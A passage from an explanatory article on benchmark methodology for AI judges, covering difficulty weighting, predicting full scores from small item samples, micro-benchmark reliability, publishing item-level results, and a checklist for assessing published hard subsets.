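That swap illustrates the method's main weakness, which is that it gives enormous credit for lucky answers. A model that guesses on a ten-option question is right 10% of the time, so both of those rates could come from luck. If one question has ten times the difficulty score of another, and one model solved the first while 29 solved the second, solving the first is worth 290 times as much. By contrast, an IRT model with a guessing floor gives almost no credit for solving a question far beyond the tested model's ability.

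Wrong labels cause the same problem. If most good models reject a wrong official answer, the question gets a high difficulty score, and the few models that match the error share the credit. Difficulty weighting would be even riskier on two-answer items, where guessing succeeds half the time. Reporting accuracy by difficulty band also shows which judges do well on hard items, and it lets readers choose their own weights.

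### Predicting the full score from a few items

A third alternative is to test a new model on a small set of items and predict its score on the rest from earlier models' results. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the main tests, every method could use 50 items per new model. The error measure was the average gap between the estimated and true scores.

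In the first test, where the earlier and new models were chosen at random from the same collection, most methods beat the plain average of a random sample. One of the best and simplest methods draws a random sample, then uses regression on earlier models' results to predict the full score. It reduced the average gap by 37%. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the one that worked best in cross-validation reduced it by 42%. So most of the gain came from the regression, and choosing the items carefully added little.

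The researchers then used the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a new model comes out.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
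| Clustering combined with IRT (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with a correction for prediction error (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression was now off by more than 13 points, and quadrupling the number of items hardly helped. Only AIPW still beat the plain average overall, doing so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Like prediction-powered inference, it predicts the untested results and then corrects the total using its errors on the tested items, so bad predictions make it less precise without biasing it much. Even so, its advantage was only 13% with 50 items and almost vanished with 200. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) later found the same pattern on seven benchmarks, where AIPW was the only structured method that beat a random-sample average for models unlike the earlier ones.

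Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full scores of several safety benchmarks. But they tested this on a random quarter of their models, which is the easier of the two situations.

Random samples have to be reasonably large to rank models reliably. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measures how far apart two models' accuracies must be before a small test reliably puts them in the right order. With ten items from MMLU, one leading selection method needed a difference of 12.5 points, and random selection needed more. With 500 items, both needed 2 points. On three of the four benchmarks, random samples became competitive with the selection methods at about 250 items.

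Testing models on the same random sample ranks them more accurately than the error in each score suggests, because an unusually easy or hard sample tends to shift all their scores in the same direction. But *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) warns that results can still vary considerably from one random sample to the next.

None of these studies tested AI judges on pairs of answers, but their results support random sampling within bands, which does not depend on the next judge resembling the previous ones.

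### Publishing the result for every item

Many checks need each judge's result on each item, which benchmark makers rarely publish. With only a table of averages, readers can't tell whether two judges missed the same pairs, so they can't compute the standard error of the difference between the judges' scores. They also can't apply their own weights, look for wrong labels, or measure how closely a judge's errors match the filter's.

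In *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing results for every item should be normal practice. They built OpenEval, a public collection that by April 2026 had grown to more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets, with over 8 million responses and scores.

One of their examples comes from BabiQA, a set of simple deduction puzzles. A model might be told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped 1,000 of these items by which models succeeded on them, they found three clusters that largely corresponded to the items' correct answers, such as "mouse" or "wolf". Some models apparently did well partly because they tended to name certain animals. This tendency isn't visible in the overall accuracy, which was meant to measure deduction.

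The main objection to publishing test items is that they end up in training data. Some researchers therefore want benchmark makers to encrypt their data or keep it behind closed interfaces. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to detect such contamination. As a compromise, a maker can keep the prompts and answers private but publish a row for each item with an anonymous identifier, its band, its sampling rate, its audit result and every judge's verdict on every run. These rows are enough for all the calculations in this section and reveal almost nothing that a model could memorise.

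A report should also include the evaluation settings. In *Every Eval Ever*, a 2026 project offering a common format for evaluation results, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B had published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because the test was run with different software.

### Checklist for reading a published hard subset

| Question | Sign of trouble | Check that would settle it |
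|---|---|---|
| What did the maker leave out? | The test contains only items that some model failed | Test the judges on a random sample of the discarded items |
| Do the scores come from fresh runs? | The filter model scores close to zero and similar models score far higher | Run the filter model again with the same settings |
| Did the filter favour some judges? | Judges similar to the filter rank unusually low | See whether judges that share more of the filter's errors lose more points between a random sample of the pool and the hard subset |
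| Are the labels right? | Strong judges do worse than weak ones, or agree with each other against the label | Have experts relabel a random sample without seeing any verdicts |
| Is the test large enough? | Neighbouring judges are less than two standard errors apart | Compare the judges item by item and compute the standard error of the difference |
| Does the mix of items match the intended use? | The maker reports a single score, mostly from close calls | Weight the accuracy in each band by its share of your own items |
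| Do the hard items predict the outcome that matters? | The evidence is a correlation that depends on a few very bad models | Compare how well the easier and harder halves predict results in actual use |
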